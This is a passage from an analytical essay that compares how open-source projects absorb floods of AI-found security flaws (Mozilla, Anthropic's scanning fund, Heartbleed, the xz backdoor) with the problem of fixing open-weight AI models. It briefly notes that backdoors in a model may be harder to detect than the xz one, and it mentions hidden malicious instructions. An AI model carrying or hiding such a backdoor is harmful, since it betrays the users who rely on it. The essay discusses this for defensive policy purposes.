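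Organisations with paid staff have coped much better. Mozilla, which has hundreds of employees, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Businesses using an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. These results are the best evidence in the software record that a mid-sized organisation can handle a volume of safety findings that would overwhelm a tiny one, though Mozilla is far better known and better funded than most organisations of its size.

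Intermediaries who check flaws before reporting them also seem to help. Cornelißen runs a small service that looks for software flaws and checks each one before reporting it. By his own account, it had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. However, he is describing his own work, and a hundred reports are much easier to check than thousands.

Large AI developers have also started to pay for repairs. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The company also offers projects free scans, but its *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and that brand-new projects don't usually qualify. The free scans therefore go mainly to projects already above Nather's line, though this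 does spare struggling volunteers more unchecked reports.

AI may eventually write the fixes as well. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so this limit may not last long.

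The backlog has not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. In AI safety, the most likely parallel is that the largest developers and government institutes will test open-weight models cheaply and in bulk, then send the results to small teams that can't act on them. More mid-sized developers would help only if they repaired other developers' models.

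### Where the comparison breaks down

People who run flawed software usually want the fix because the flaw harms them. With an open-weight model, the danger often comes from the person running it. If a developer publishes a safer version of a model that can help with weapons, a bank will install it, but a criminal will keep the old one. Distributors are best at delivering fixes, which helps least against deliberate misuse. It helps much more against dangers that users want to avoid, such as hidden malicious instructions or bad medical advice.

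AI models are also harder to repair than software. The fix for Heartbleed was a simple check on the length of a message, which any programmer could read. Nobody can yet read a model's weights like that, and retraining a model to remove one fault can cause others. A backdoor in a model also might not produce a sign as visible as the half-second delay that exposed the xz backdoor. AI therefore depends more than software does on testing before release, and distributors have a mixed record of catching flaws that early.

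Heartbleed and XZ are also a poor sample, because they are famous for having gone wrong. If 60% of important projects have unpaid maintainers, as in Tidelift's survey, then about six in ten disasters would involve unpaid maintainers even if pay made no difference. Large companies make the same kinds of mistake. In February 2014, two months before Heartbleed was disclosed, Apple, then one of the richest companies in the world, fixed a flaw in its own encryption code. A single repeated line had made iPhones skip a security check for more than a year.

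The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Freund found the XZ backdoor partly by luck, so there may be others that nobody has found. Some attacks fail and attract little attention. In April 2024, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, reported that strangers had pressed an OpenJS project to make them maintainers, much as Jia Tan's allies had done, and that the project had refused. A fair test would choose a few hundred projects by how many people depend on them, record their staff and funding, and count the serious flaws that appeared over the next ten years, adjusting for how hard people had looked for them.
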